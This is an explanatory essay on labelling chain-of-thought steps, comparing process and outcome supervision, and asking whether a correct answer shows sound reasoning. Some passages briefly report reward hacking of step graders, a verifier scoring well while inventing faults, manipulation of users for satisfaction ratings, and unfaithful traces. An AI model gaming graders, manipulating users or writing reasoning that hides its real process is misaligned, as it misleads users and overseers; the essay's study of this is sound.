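# Judging Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Step by Step: Why a Correct Answer Does Not Show That the Reasoning Is True

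## Steps, answers and labels

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, with each new piece depending on the text before it. Given a problem in arithmetic, physics or law, it usually writes out some working before it answers. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, or a trace. Models produce it mainly because their answers improve when they do, but people also read it as the explanation of the answer, since it consists of ordinary prose and symbols.

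A model can write false steps and still reach the correct answer. For many problems, people can also check the answer quickly without reading the steps, so it is fair to ask why anyone should judge whether each step is true.

Take a problem small enough to check by eye. Three boxes hold 12 pens each, and 6 of the pens are broken. How many are usable? A model writes:

1. 3 times 12 is 38.
2. 8 are broken.
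3. 38 minus 8 is 30.

There are really 36 pens, 6 of them broken, so 30 is correct. The trace's total and its count of broken pens are both 2 too high, so the errors cancel in the subtraction.

The pen example is invented, but real traces also reach correct answers through false steps. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about a six-sided die. The task was to find how much more likely a number above 3 is than two even numbers in a row. The true probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, a difference of 25 percentage points. The model wrote 1/3 and 1/12, which are both too low by 1/6, so the difference is still 25 percentage points.

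### Cutting a trace into steps

Steps can't be labeled until it is clear where each one ends, and the simplest rule is to end a step at each line break. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treat each line of a solution as a step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to write one step per line so that this rule would work. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked in the prompt for numbered steps, each with one logical operation.

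Text is harder to divide into steps when a model has formatted it in its own way. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, in which experts marked the errors. Some solutions had line breaks in the middle of a thought, while others had several inferences in one paragraph. The team removed every line break and had a language model insert new ones. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team discarded any whose final answer had changed. For long traces in which a model often reconsiders its reasoning, Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, divided about 2,000 examples into new steps by meaning and trained a model on them to mark the step boundaries itself.

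How a trace is divided into steps affects the labels. If the pens trace is written on one line, it becomes a single step containing two falsehoods and a sound subtraction, and the only sensible label for it is "false". The share of false steps then rises from two thirds to all of them, even though the wording of the reasoning is the same. Error rates per step from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the traces in both are divided in the same way.

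### What an answer check catches

An answer check compares the final answer with a reference answer and ignores everything before it. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, every answer is a whole number, so Uesato and colleagues could test whether two strings matched. Physics answers need more judgement, and Yeadon and colleagues accepted algebraically equivalent forms but not answers that agreed only through rounding, so 0.18 does not automatically match a reference of 0.175. Errors in the reference answer can also make the check wrong. When the same team closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, they judged 16 of the reference answers to be wrong or unphysical.

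If the reference answer is correct, a failed check suggests that the reasoning contains an error. Ling and colleagues found at least one mistaken step behind every wrong answer they observed. The check does not show where the mistake is, however, and a pass is even less informative. The pens trace passes, and so does one that reads "3 times 12 is 36, and 36 minus 6 is 30". Traces that pass with an error in them are false positives. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that the same problem arises with whole systems, because evaluating outcomes alone cannot distinguish a system that reliably builds correct intermediate steps from one that exploits shortcuts.

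Developers face this choice again when they train models. Outcome supervision gives feedback based only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Developers can use either kind of feedback to train a reward model, which learns to score answers or steps. They can then use the scores to pick the best of many outputs or to train another model. In the outcome-supervised reward model that Uesato and colleagues built, every step is labeled by whether the final answer is correct. The pens trace would be labeled (1,1,1) in the training data, so the false step "3 times 12 is 38" would count as correct. The process-supervised model of Lightman and colleagues estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution, so one step that the model rates as very likely wrong gives the whole solution a low score.

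### Four questions about a step

When judging a step, it helps to ask separately whether it is true, whether it follows from what came before, whether it is relevant to the problem, and whether it helped produce the answer.

| Step | True? | Follows? | Relevant? | Helped to produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times 12 is 38 | No | No | Yes | In the written argument, yes; in the model, unknown |
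| 8 are broken | No | No | Yes | In the written argument, yes; in the model, unknown |
| 38 minus 8 is 30 | Yes, as arithmetic | Yes, from steps 1 and 2 | Yes | In the written argument, yes; in the model, unknown |

A step is true, or has veracity, if its own claim is correct, and it is valid if that claim follows from its premises. Ling and colleagues define a step as deductively valid if it can be deduced from the question, its context and all the earlier steps. A chain of *m* steps is valid only if every step is: V(S) = V(s₁) ∧ … ∧ V(sₘ), where each V is 1 for valid or 0 for invalid and ∧ means "and". The three steps in the pens trace have values 0, 0 and 1, so V(S) is 0.

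Truth and validity agree at every step in this example, but a slightly different step could be valid and false, or true and invalid. If the model had kept its false total but used the right number of broken pens, it would have concluded that 32 pens are usable, which is false even though it follows from the earlier steps. In "Some pens always break, so 30 are usable", the conclusion is true but the premise doesn't support it.

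*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) gives an example of a step that is true but irrelevant. The problem asks what Mr. Benson paid for concert tickets, but the trace starts by correctly calculating that Mr. Doe paid $400. It then contradicts itself about the size of a discount and gets a subtraction wrong, yet ends with the correct answer, $476. The paper's method marks down the step about Mr. Doe, though the paper acknowledges that relevance is partly subjective. Yeadon and colleagues count an irrelevant statement as an error only if it is false.

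Whether a step helped produce the answer is the hardest of these questions to settle by reading. The written argument depends on 38 and 8 to get 30, but the model may have reached 30 another way and written the steps to fit. Steps are called faithful if they reflect the process that produced the answer. Researchers study faithfulness by changing steps and checking whether the answer changes.

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) classify the criteria differently. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, their survey, sorts those in use into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A step is factual if reliable sources, including the problem statement, support it, so "8 are broken" is not factual. A step is valid if it contains no logical errors and, in mathematics, calculates correctly, so "3 times 12 is 38" is invalid in their scheme. A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it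 needs. Their example of an incoherent step is "Next, we add 42 to 16" in a trace where no 42 has appeared. The pens trace is coherent because 38 and 8 both appear before the subtraction, but deleting step 2 would make step 3 incoherent. Utility is a step's contribution to reaching the correct final answer.

The question "is it true?" thus falls partly under factuality and partly under validity, and "does it follow?" falls partly under validity and partly under coherence. Relevance belongs with utility in the narrow sense of progress along a known solution. Utility in the broader sense can be misleading. Researchers estimate it by sampling continuations, called rollouts, from a partial trace and measuring how well they do. A continuation from "3 times 12 is 38" that subtracts the 6 broken pens given in the problem reaches 32, which is wrong. If the trace also contains the false statement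 "8 are broken", the natural continuation reaches 30, which is correct. The second error makes the correct answer more likely, so it counts as a useful step by this measure. The estimate also covers only where a step tends to lead, not what produced the answer in a particular trace.

### Four ways to label the same trace

Annotators have to reduce all this to a mark that they can apply thousands of times. The main conventions give the pens trace these labels:

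| Convention | Pens trace |
|---|---|
| A truth value for each step | (0,0,1) |
| "Correct so far" | (0,0,0) |
| Index of the first false step | 1 |
| Positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative | (negative, no label, no label) |

Giving each step its own truth value keeps the most detail about individual claims, but it doesn't record how the steps depend on each other. The labels (0,0,1) don't show that the third step, which is true, takes both its numbers from the two false steps before it. A trace with two irrelevant false remarks followed by a sound, independent derivation would get the same labels.

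Uesato and colleagues use the "correct so far" convention. Their annotators looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before it counts as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. A true statement can therefore be labelled 0 because it leads to a dead end or because it comes after the first major mistake. In the pens trace, the labels don't show that "8 are broken" is a new mistake or that the subtraction is sound.

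The index of the first false step gives the same information in a single number, if both conventions define a mistake the same way. Zheng and colleagues count from zero, so they would write 0 for the pens trace and −1 for a trace with no error. Recording only the first error saves a lot of effort but also loses a lot of information. Ten truth values can form 1,024 patterns, whereas a ten-step trace has only 11 possible places for a first error, counting "none".

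The three-way scheme comes from Lightman and colleagues. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, with no computation that is hard to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. For example, remarking that three boxes are more than two would be neutral at best. The scheme accounts for relevance, which the other conventions leave out, but a negative label can mean either a false claim or a true one that was out of place. In most of their data, labelling also stopped at the first negative step, so the pens trace would get only one label. The team stopped there to limit the cost and to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple, since the step labels then added only the location of the first mistake.

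### Where labellers have to make a ruling

The subtraction in step 3 carries forward an earlier error, and existing rules for labelling such steps conflict. The annotation guide for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, tells annotators to mark a step incorrect if it derives from an incorrect one, even when its own logic is sound. Zheng and colleagues consider the status of such steps debatable, so they stop at the earliest error. The dataset for *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) leaves out every step after the first error. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, a later step that only restates the position can still count as correct, but one that uses the earlier error to reach a conclusion is incorrect and usually inherits the original error's type. If a trace falsely reports a dog's bark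 and then picks an answer because of it, the choice of answer counts as an error about what is in the recording.

A separate category avoids forcing the step into "true" or "false". Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, link each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A step with a flaw of its own is a native error, while a step that is sound in itself but has an incorrect premise is an accumulation error. Steps 1 and 2 of the pens trace are native errors, and step 3, whose premises are steps 1 and 2, is an accumulation error. This keeps the information that (0,0,1) and (0,0,0) each lose, but it requires working out the links, and one missed link can make an accumulation error look like a correct step. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in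 Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) gets a similar result by labelling premise and conclusion separately, with a category for a correct conclusion from false premises, where the 30 usable pens would belong.

Traces that change course cause a different problem. Suppose the model adds a fourth line: "Wait, 3 times 12 is 36 and only 6 are broken, so 30." The index of the first false step stays at 1, and "correct so far" becomes (0,0,0,0), although the last line is right. Yang and colleagues wrote two rules for this case. Error propagation means that a step is incorrect if it builds on a mistake. Error cessation means that a step is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. Their labels would be (0,0,0,1).

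They also tested three existing reward models on solutions with correct answers. One of them, MathShepherd-PRM-7B, classified 79% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 27% of those that contained a mistake and later corrected it. The best of the three classified 98% and 88% as correct. Yang and colleagues consider this gap a defect. It is one if the score is used to pick out promising solutions, but if the label is meant to record whether every claim in the solution is true, a solution with a corrected mistake should be rejected.

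A model can try an idea and then drop it without making an error. Yeadon and colleagues allow a model to propose, test and abandon an approach in its trace, but they mark any false claim made along the way, including a calculation error that led the model to give up a good idea. How to treat such exploration was the largest source of disagreement in their pilot study.

Grading schemes differ on how to treat a solution that omits a justification but states nothing false. Yeadon and colleagues do not label a step false merely because its justification is incomplete, but Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. Graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs written by language models, give a small penalty for skipping a step that needs little reasoning, but they mark a proof incorrect if it leaves out a long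 algebraic computation, even if the model has outlined the method. If a model calls a step trivial and it is not obviously so, graders are to assume that the model cannot derive it. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) distinguishes a critical error, which breaks the logical chain, from a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) records the first fatal error and, separately, any recoverable ones, which need not invalidate the proof.

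Each policy on omissions has a drawback. If only false assertions count as errors, a model can lower its error count by writing less, and a trace consisting only of "30 pens are usable" would have no errors. If gaps count too, the label depends on how much a particular reader can fill in. People disagree about what a trace needs to spell out. Lee and Hockenmaier point to the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which the annotators of one dataset marked as necessary and those of another marked as unnecessary.

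Some steps are ambiguous, including one in the pens trace. The step "38 minus 8 is 30" is true as arithmetic, but if it means that 38 pens less 8 broken ones leaves 30, it repeats two false claims about the boxes. A labeller who read it as a claim about the pens would write (0,0,0), while one who read it as arithmetic would write (0,0,1). A written rule can settle this case, but no set of rules covers every ambiguous step. Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark doubtful steps, such as subtly misleading ones, as "neutral", and decided how to count that label only when they scored solutions. Counting neutral steps as positive worked best for picking solutions with correct answers.

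## Why judge the steps when the answer can be checked

Some people need the steps themselves. Uesato and colleagues, who made the first full comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task, begin with education. An answer without an explanation the student can follow may confuse more than it explains. A tutoring program can automatically discard worked solutions that end in a wrong answer, but solutions that reach the right answer through bad steps are much harder to filter out, so those are the ones students see.

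One example, deliberately chosen for its bad reasoning, comes from a model trained only on final answers. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly works out that he uses 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and answers 12. The answer is right, but the second half of the explanation wouldn't help a child learn how to solve the problem.

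Unlike the other reasons for labelling steps, this one assumes only that somebody reads them. A student learns from the text, so the reason would hold even if the model had found the answer in some other way.

### What else the labels are for

Many tasks have no answer to check. In *The spectrum* (2022), an early statement of this argument, the AI research organisation Ought gives the examples of forecasts over decades, government policy and institutional planning, where data on outcomes is difficult or impossible to get. People already trust some conclusions of this kind because of the reasoning behind them. Archaeologists, for example, date the first stone tools from the age of the sediment around them. Lightman and colleagues expected easily checked answers to become rarer in domains more complex than school mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that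 theorem proving already lacks such answers, because the task is to write the derivation and there may be no final number to check.

The argument assumes that people can judge steps without knowing the outcome, and the early datasets didn't test that. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer because it sometimes helped them clear up their own misunderstandings. Shao and colleagues came closer to testing the assumption. They trained a verifier on experts' scores to find faults in proofs without a reference solution, then used it to train a model that writes proofs. The proof-writing model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. But the verifier gives one score to a whole proof, so this result supports checking the reasoning more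 than labelling every step.

A step label also locates the error, which matters for training. A reward model trained only on final answers has to infer where a wrong solution went wrong, a problem Lightman and colleagues call credit assignment. Final-answer feedback gives especially little information on hard problems. If 90% of a model's solutions fail, another failure carries only about 0.15 bits of information, because it was already likely. If that solution has ten steps and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them, its position adds another 3.3 bits.

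*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a theorem on how many examples a verifier needs. For a chain of *n* steps, outcome supervision needs about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples as process supervision, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. It recommends step labels only where someone can verify that the chain has no redundant steps, and treats answer feedback as equally efficient elsewhere. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) makes the stronger claim that step labels become necessary beyond a critical chain length.

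A model that reaches a correct answer by luck may not do so again. Yeadon and colleagues list three ways to reach a correct answer without a valid argument: a memorised item, a guess, and an error whose effect cancels out. The die problem from Ling and colleagues is an example of the third. If the problem had been to divide the probability of rolling a number above 3 by the probability of rolling two even numbers in a row, the model's false steps, 1/3 and 1/12, would have given 4 instead of 2. Labelling those steps as false would have revealed this risk, which the answer check missed. This argument assumes that the model will approach the next problem the way it wrote out this one, so it depends on the steps being faithful.

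For AI safety researchers, the main reason to judge the steps is that an acceptable output can hide an unacceptable process. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction, which might steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action separately, an action gets no extra reward for changing what users will want later, so training doesn't encourage the steering. Ought had the same worry about outcome measures in general, because it may be easier for a capable enough system to corrupt the measure than to do the task.

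Yeadon and colleagues use physics errors as a stand-in for this problem, because deployed models rarely misbehave on demand and planted misbehaviour may not resemble the real thing. A false step in a derivation isn't misconduct, but it is similar in that the conclusion doesn't reveal it. The labels can catch actual misconduct only if the steps show what the system is doing. Uesato and colleagues warn that they may not, since most of the reasoning happens inside the network, and consider this warning especially important where a model might deceive.

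### How much a correct answer shows

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's traces is sound, meaning that every step is true and follows from what came before, and that sound traces always reach the correct answer. Unsound traces reach it with probability *g*. With *p* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.25, 600 of every 1,000 traces are sound, and all of them pass the answer check. Of the other 400, 100 pass as well. So 600 of the 700 passing traces are sound, or 86%. In general:

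P(sound given correct) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*g*)

| Chance that an unsound trace is right | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.5 (a guess at a yes/no question) | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| *g* = 0.25 (a guess among four options) | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| *g* = 0.01 (a number that is hard to hit by accident) | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The formula is easier to use with odds. A correct answer multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by 1/*g*. It doubles them on a yes/no question, quadruples them on a question with four options, and multiplies them by 100 if only one unsound trace in 100 would reach the right number. This is a good reason to prefer free numerical answers to multiple choice when nobody will read the steps.

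A correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems, because fewer traces are sound to begin with. If only a tenth of the traces are sound and the rest have a one in four chance of picking the right option on a multiple-choice question, more than two thirds of the correct answers come from unsound reasoning. Free numerical answers are harder to guess, but even they stop helping much if the problem is hard enough. If one trace in a thousand is sound (*p* = 0.001) and unsound traces reach the right number 1% of the time (*g* = 0.01), only 9% of correct answers come from sound reasoning. On very hard questions, then, a correct answer may show little about the reasoning unless *g* falls along with *p*.

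The format of the question does not determine *g*, although the table assumes it does for simplicity, because unsound traces are not random guesses. Many contain one slip in an otherwise good argument, a false remark that no later step uses, or an error that the model later corrects. Yeadon and colleagues chose questions with exact answers to make guessing harder, but *g* in their data is still about 0.22, close to the 0.25 expected from a blind guess among four options. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied texts, *g* is about one half for traces with a step that departs from the text.

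How much a correct answer shows about the reasoning also depends on the subject. Uesato and colleagues think mathematics is a favourable case, because false steps there usually prevent a correct answer. In other subjects, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. Suppose that honest advice satisfies 70% of users and manipulative advice satisfies 90%. Learning that a user is satisfied then multiplies the odds that the advice was honest by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so satisfaction is slight evidence against honest advice.

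### What a wrong answer shows

True premises and valid steps can't lead to a false conclusion. So if a problem has one correct answer and a trace ends in a different one, at least one step is false or doesn't follow. A correct answer doesn't show that every step is true and valid, because false premises can imply a true conclusion. For example, a trace can start from false premises about the number of pens, subtract 8 broken ones from 38, and still get the correct answer of 30. Ling and colleagues found correct answers reached through mistaken steps in every model they tested, including GPT-4.

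Lightman and colleagues used the asymmetry to decide which solutions to label. They mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. This used labellers' time efficiently, but only about 14% of the solutions in the resulting dataset end correctly. The dataset therefore has few solutions with a correct answer and a false step, which are the ones an answer check misses.

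A wrong answer shows faulty reasoning only if the problem is well posed and the reference answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because it required a value for the maximum number of load cycles but didn't give one. The reference answer assumed 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would have been marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

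Wrong reference answers can make a failed check much weaker evidence that a trace is unsound. Suppose that 16% of the reference answers are wrong, roughly the share that Yeadon and colleagues found in the benchmark questions they examined closely, and that sound traces fail on exactly those questions. If *p* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.25, then 96 sound traces and 300 unsound ones fail out of every 1,000, so about a quarter of the failing traces are sound. The share of passing traces that are sound changes much less, from 0.86 to 0.83.

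Correct steps also often fail to achieve the goal when a software agent, which acts on websites and other programs, meets an obstacle outside its control. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give the example of an agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add the product to the basket. The user's goal is unmet, although the agent made no mistake. They therefore score the process and the outcome separately, and don't deduct process points for such obstacles.

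### Multiplying the steps

Step labels are difficult to combine into a verdict on the whole trace because small chances of error accumulate. If each step has a 0.98 chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are correct is 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.90 for 5 steps, 0.67 for 20, and 0.13 for 100.

Part of this penalty is fair, since a longer argument has more places to go wrong. But if a grader rates even true steps slightly below 1, multiplying the ratings also lowers the scores of long solutions that contain no errors. A five-step solution with four steps rated 0.98 and one doubtful step rated 0.75 scores 0.69, while a 20-step solution with every step rated 0.98 scores 0.67. Splitting one step into two can lower the score without changing the argument.

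Ought's programming tutorial *Checking reasoning steps* includes a correct solution to a problem in which Beth bakes 4 times 2 dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. A model rates the solution's four steps, all of them correct, at 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83. Multiplying these ratings gives a score of 0.18, which wrongly suggests that the solution is probably faulty.

Multiplying the ratings is valid in this example, even if the steps aren't independent. Each step in the tutorial is rated on whether it is correct "assuming that the previous steps are correct", and the chance that a whole chain is correct is the chance that the first step is correct, times the chance that the second is correct given the first, and so on. The problem is that the ratings are far too low.

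When a grader rates each step on its own, multiplying the ratings assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has misread the question, which would make all ten of its steps false, and that otherwise all ten are true. Each step has a 0.9 chance of being true, and so does the whole trace, but the product is 0.35. The correct score here is the lowest step rating, because the steps are either all true or all false. Lightman and colleagues tried both methods for choosing among solutions. With neutral steps counted as positive, the product picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems and the minimum for 77.6%, so the choice of method mattered little in their data. They note that the product creates a slight bias against longer solutions.

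Some step scores already account for the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same doubt repeatedly. The "correct so far" labels of Uesato and colleagues produce such scores, as do the labels in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which apply to the whole trace up to each step. In the 20-step example, these scores would fall from 0.98 after the first step to 0.67 after the last. That last score is already the chance that the whole trace is correct, whereas multiplying all 20 scores gives 0.014.

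Scores from rollouts estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer from the current step, rather than whether that step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that, for reward models trained on rollouts, choosing solutions by the last step's score gives better results than using the product or minimum of all the step scores. For reward models trained on human labels or another model's judgements, the product and minimum work better than the last score.

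Adding step scores instead of multiplying them avoids the harsh penalty, but it rewards a high expected number of correct steps rather than a high probability that all steps are correct. *The Critical Horizon* contrasts these two quantities. Suppose one model gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.95, independently, and another gets all 20 right 90% of the time and all 20 wrong otherwise. The first averages 19 correct steps and the second 18, but the first gets the whole argument right only 36% of the time, compared with 90% for the second. The second model is clearly better for a proof, where one false step can invalidate the rest.

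The cookie tutorial ends with the question of how anyone can trust a long argument if the product always shrinks. One way is to also check the final answer. If a 20-step trace has a 0.67 chance of being sound and *g* is 0.25, that chance rises to 0.89 when the answer is correct. Judging the steps and checking the answer work best together when there is a known answer to compare against.

### When an answer check is enough

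One argument against step labels is that they take a lot of human work. Uesato and colleagues estimate that answer-based training needs 1 to 4 tokens (short pieces of text) of human supervision per question, while training on worked solutions needs hundreds. They also discarded about 20% of their step annotations because annotators disagreed too much or the problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues collected nearly 1.1 million step labels and kept about 800,000. Before the main round, each labeller had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

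Even careful experts often disagree about where an error is. In the pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 86% on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. The labels can therefore be fairly reliable on whether something is wrong but unreliable on where, which weakens the credit-assignment argument more than the others.

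*PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that search for documents before answering, reports a larger gap in an audit of its labels. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for answer steps and 0.12 for reasoning steps. But the reasoning steps were judged on whether they added useful new information, which is more subjective than whether they were true.

Training models with answer checks has also made them very capable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the first version of the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with rules that rewarded correct answers and a required format, but did not constrain the reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The team thought that human ideas of good reasoning might keep a model from finding better ways to reason.

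They had also tried process reward models and give three reasons for abandoning them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Checking whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human ones don't scale. And once a model grades the steps, they write, training inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the trained model raises its score by exploiting the grader's mistakes. This last objection counts against the safety argument, because a step grader is one more measure the model can game. The team did find process reward models useful for ranking finished outputs. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar failure with three sizes of model and two datasets. None of its many designs for step rewards gave a useful training signal, though all of them used automatic scores rather than human labels.

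Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) also raise a theoretical objection in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They prove that under standard assumptions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the length of the trace. Their method takes traces with only a known total reward and fits a reward to each step so that the step rewards add up to the totals, much like working out the prices of items from many receipts that show only the total. They conclude that any gap seen in practice between learning from outcomes and learning from steps probably comes from the training algorithms.

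This doesn't contradict *The Deterministic Horizon*, since *n*/ln *n* is within a polynomial factor, but such factors can be large. In Jia and colleagues' bound, the error grows with the length to the power 3/2 and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so doubling the length takes eight times as many examples to keep the same guarantee. The bound also depends on how well the data covers the situations a newly trained model will encounter. When a model writes text, the situation includes everything written so far, and long texts rarely repeat, so the guarantee may be weak for either kind of feedback. The theorem also treats the outcome as the sum of the step rewards, but an answer check doesn't count true steps. It gives the pens trace full marks even though the trace contains the false step 3 × 12 = 38, and fitting to such marks won't reveal the error, however many there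 are.

Ought argued for supervising process but conceded that supervising outcomes has tended to work better in machine learning. Systems trained end to end replaced more structured ones in vision and language, and such training can almost always do better on any single measure. Uesato and colleagues give chip design as a case where supervising outcomes makes sense, because power consumption and area are easy to measure, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

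Their general rule is to use outcome feedback when a "reliable and complete evaluation metric" is available, and process feedback otherwise. A reliable metric gives the right verdict, and a complete one covers everything the user cares about. Checking only the outcome is therefore incomplete for teaching, where the explanation matters, and for manipulation, where the harm happens on the way to a good rating. If a person wants only the answer and the check is sound, the probability calculation above no longer matters much, because the answer is still correct even though the trace may well be unsound.

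DeepSeek's later work shows one limit of the rule. Shao and colleagues write that models trained on final answers still often produce invalid proofs, and that their own verifier had a similar weakness. In training, it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting faults that weren't there. Shao and colleagues added a second check on whether the reported faults were real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the model that performed this check, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

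A check must also be available when someone uses the answer. Developers train models on problems with known answers, but people mostly ask questions they can't already answer, so they have no reference answer to compare against. Some answers can be checked without one. If a model gives 83 times 97 as the reason 8,051 is not prime, anyone can multiply the two numbers, regardless of how the model found them. If the answer is only that 8,051 is not prime, the reader has to redo the work or rely on the steps.

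## Whether knowledge can rest on a false step

Readers who rely on a model's steps hope to come away knowing the answer, and a false step seems to get in the way of that. Suppose someone divides 8,051 by 7, overlooks a remainder of 1, and reasons:

1. 8,051 is divisible by 7.
2. So 8,051 is not prime.

Step 2 follows from step 1, and it is true, since 8,051 is 83 times 97. This person has reached a true belief by a valid inference from a false premise. Still, few people would say that this person knows 8,051 isn't prime, because the same mistake would have led the person to believe that 71, which is prime, is divisible by 7.

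Philosophers have argued about such beliefs since 1963, when Edmund Gettier attacked the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Bernecker (2022) discusses one of his cases in *Knowledge from Falsehood and Truth-Closeness*. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified but true only by luck, so most philosophers deny that it is knowledge. They call this kind of luck epistemic luck.

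One response is the "no false lemmas" principle. As *Knowledge from Blindspots* (2023) states it, a belief counts as knowledge only if the person did not infer it from any falsehood. A lemma is an intermediate result in an argument, so a false step that a trace goes on to use is a false lemma.

Taken literally, the ban is too strict. Someone with a dozen reasons for a belief may still know it is true if one reason is false and the other eleven are strong enough. Gilbert Harman's version, which Ball and Blome-Tillmann (2014) endorse in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*, applies only to reasoning that "essentially involves false conclusions, intermediate or final". Neither version rules out every lucky belief. In a well-known example, Henry looks at the only real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts. He doesn't seem to infer anything from a falsehood, yet the usual verdict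 is that he doesn't know he is looking at a barn.

Philosophers also express the idea as a principle about deduction. Closure principles carry knowledge forward, from known premises to a conclusion that someone competently deduces from them. Counter-closure, a name that comes from Federico Luzzi, runs the other way. Ball and Blome-Tillmann defend this version:

If a person knows *q* and believes *q* solely on the basis of a competent deduction from premises that include *p*, then the person knows *p*.

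Nobody can know a falsehood. So if counter-closure is true, a reader who believes an answer solely because of a derivation doesn't know the answer when any premise of the derivation is false.

### Counting 53 people when there are 52

In 2005 Ted Warfield challenged this principle with an everyday case. He carefully counts the people at his talk, gets 53, and concludes that his 100 handouts are enough. In fact 52 people are there, because one person changed seats and he counted that person twice. His premise is false, yet he seems to know that he has enough handouts. The conclusion would be false only if he had missed at least 48 people.

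People routinely rely on slightly wrong counts and measurements. A mother whose thermometer reads 40 degrees concludes that her son has a fever, and she seems to know it even if his temperature is really 39.2. Bernecker assumes for the sake of argument that such cases are possible, and remarks that denying knowledge in Warfield's case would make knowledge rare.

Peter Klein (2008) calls premises like these useful falsehoods, and some of his examples involve no measuring. In one, a man believes his secretary told him on Friday that he has an appointment on Monday. She actually told him on Thursday, but he still seems to know about the appointment. In another, a child infers that there will be presents under the tree because her parents have told her that Santa will bring them.

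Klein's definition requires that the false belief be justified, that it support the conclusion, and that it be essential in causing the person to believe the conclusion. The false belief must also entail a truth that supports the conclusion, and the person's evidence for the false belief must support that truth too. In the handout case, the truth could be "there are fewer than 60 people here". On Klein's view, it is enough that Warfield could have reasoned from this truth, even if he actually reasoned from the false belief.

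Branden Fitelson (2010) strengthened the challenge with a case in which the person would not have known the conclusion if the premise had been true. At 2:56 he looks out of his window for the clock on a bell tower, but a passing truck hides it. A minute later he looks at his watch, which is a minute slow and reads 2:56. He reasons that it is exactly 2:56, so he is not late for his 7 o'clock meeting. If it really had been 2:56, he would have read the time from the tower clock. That clock has been stuck at 2:56 for some time, so he would have been right only by luck.

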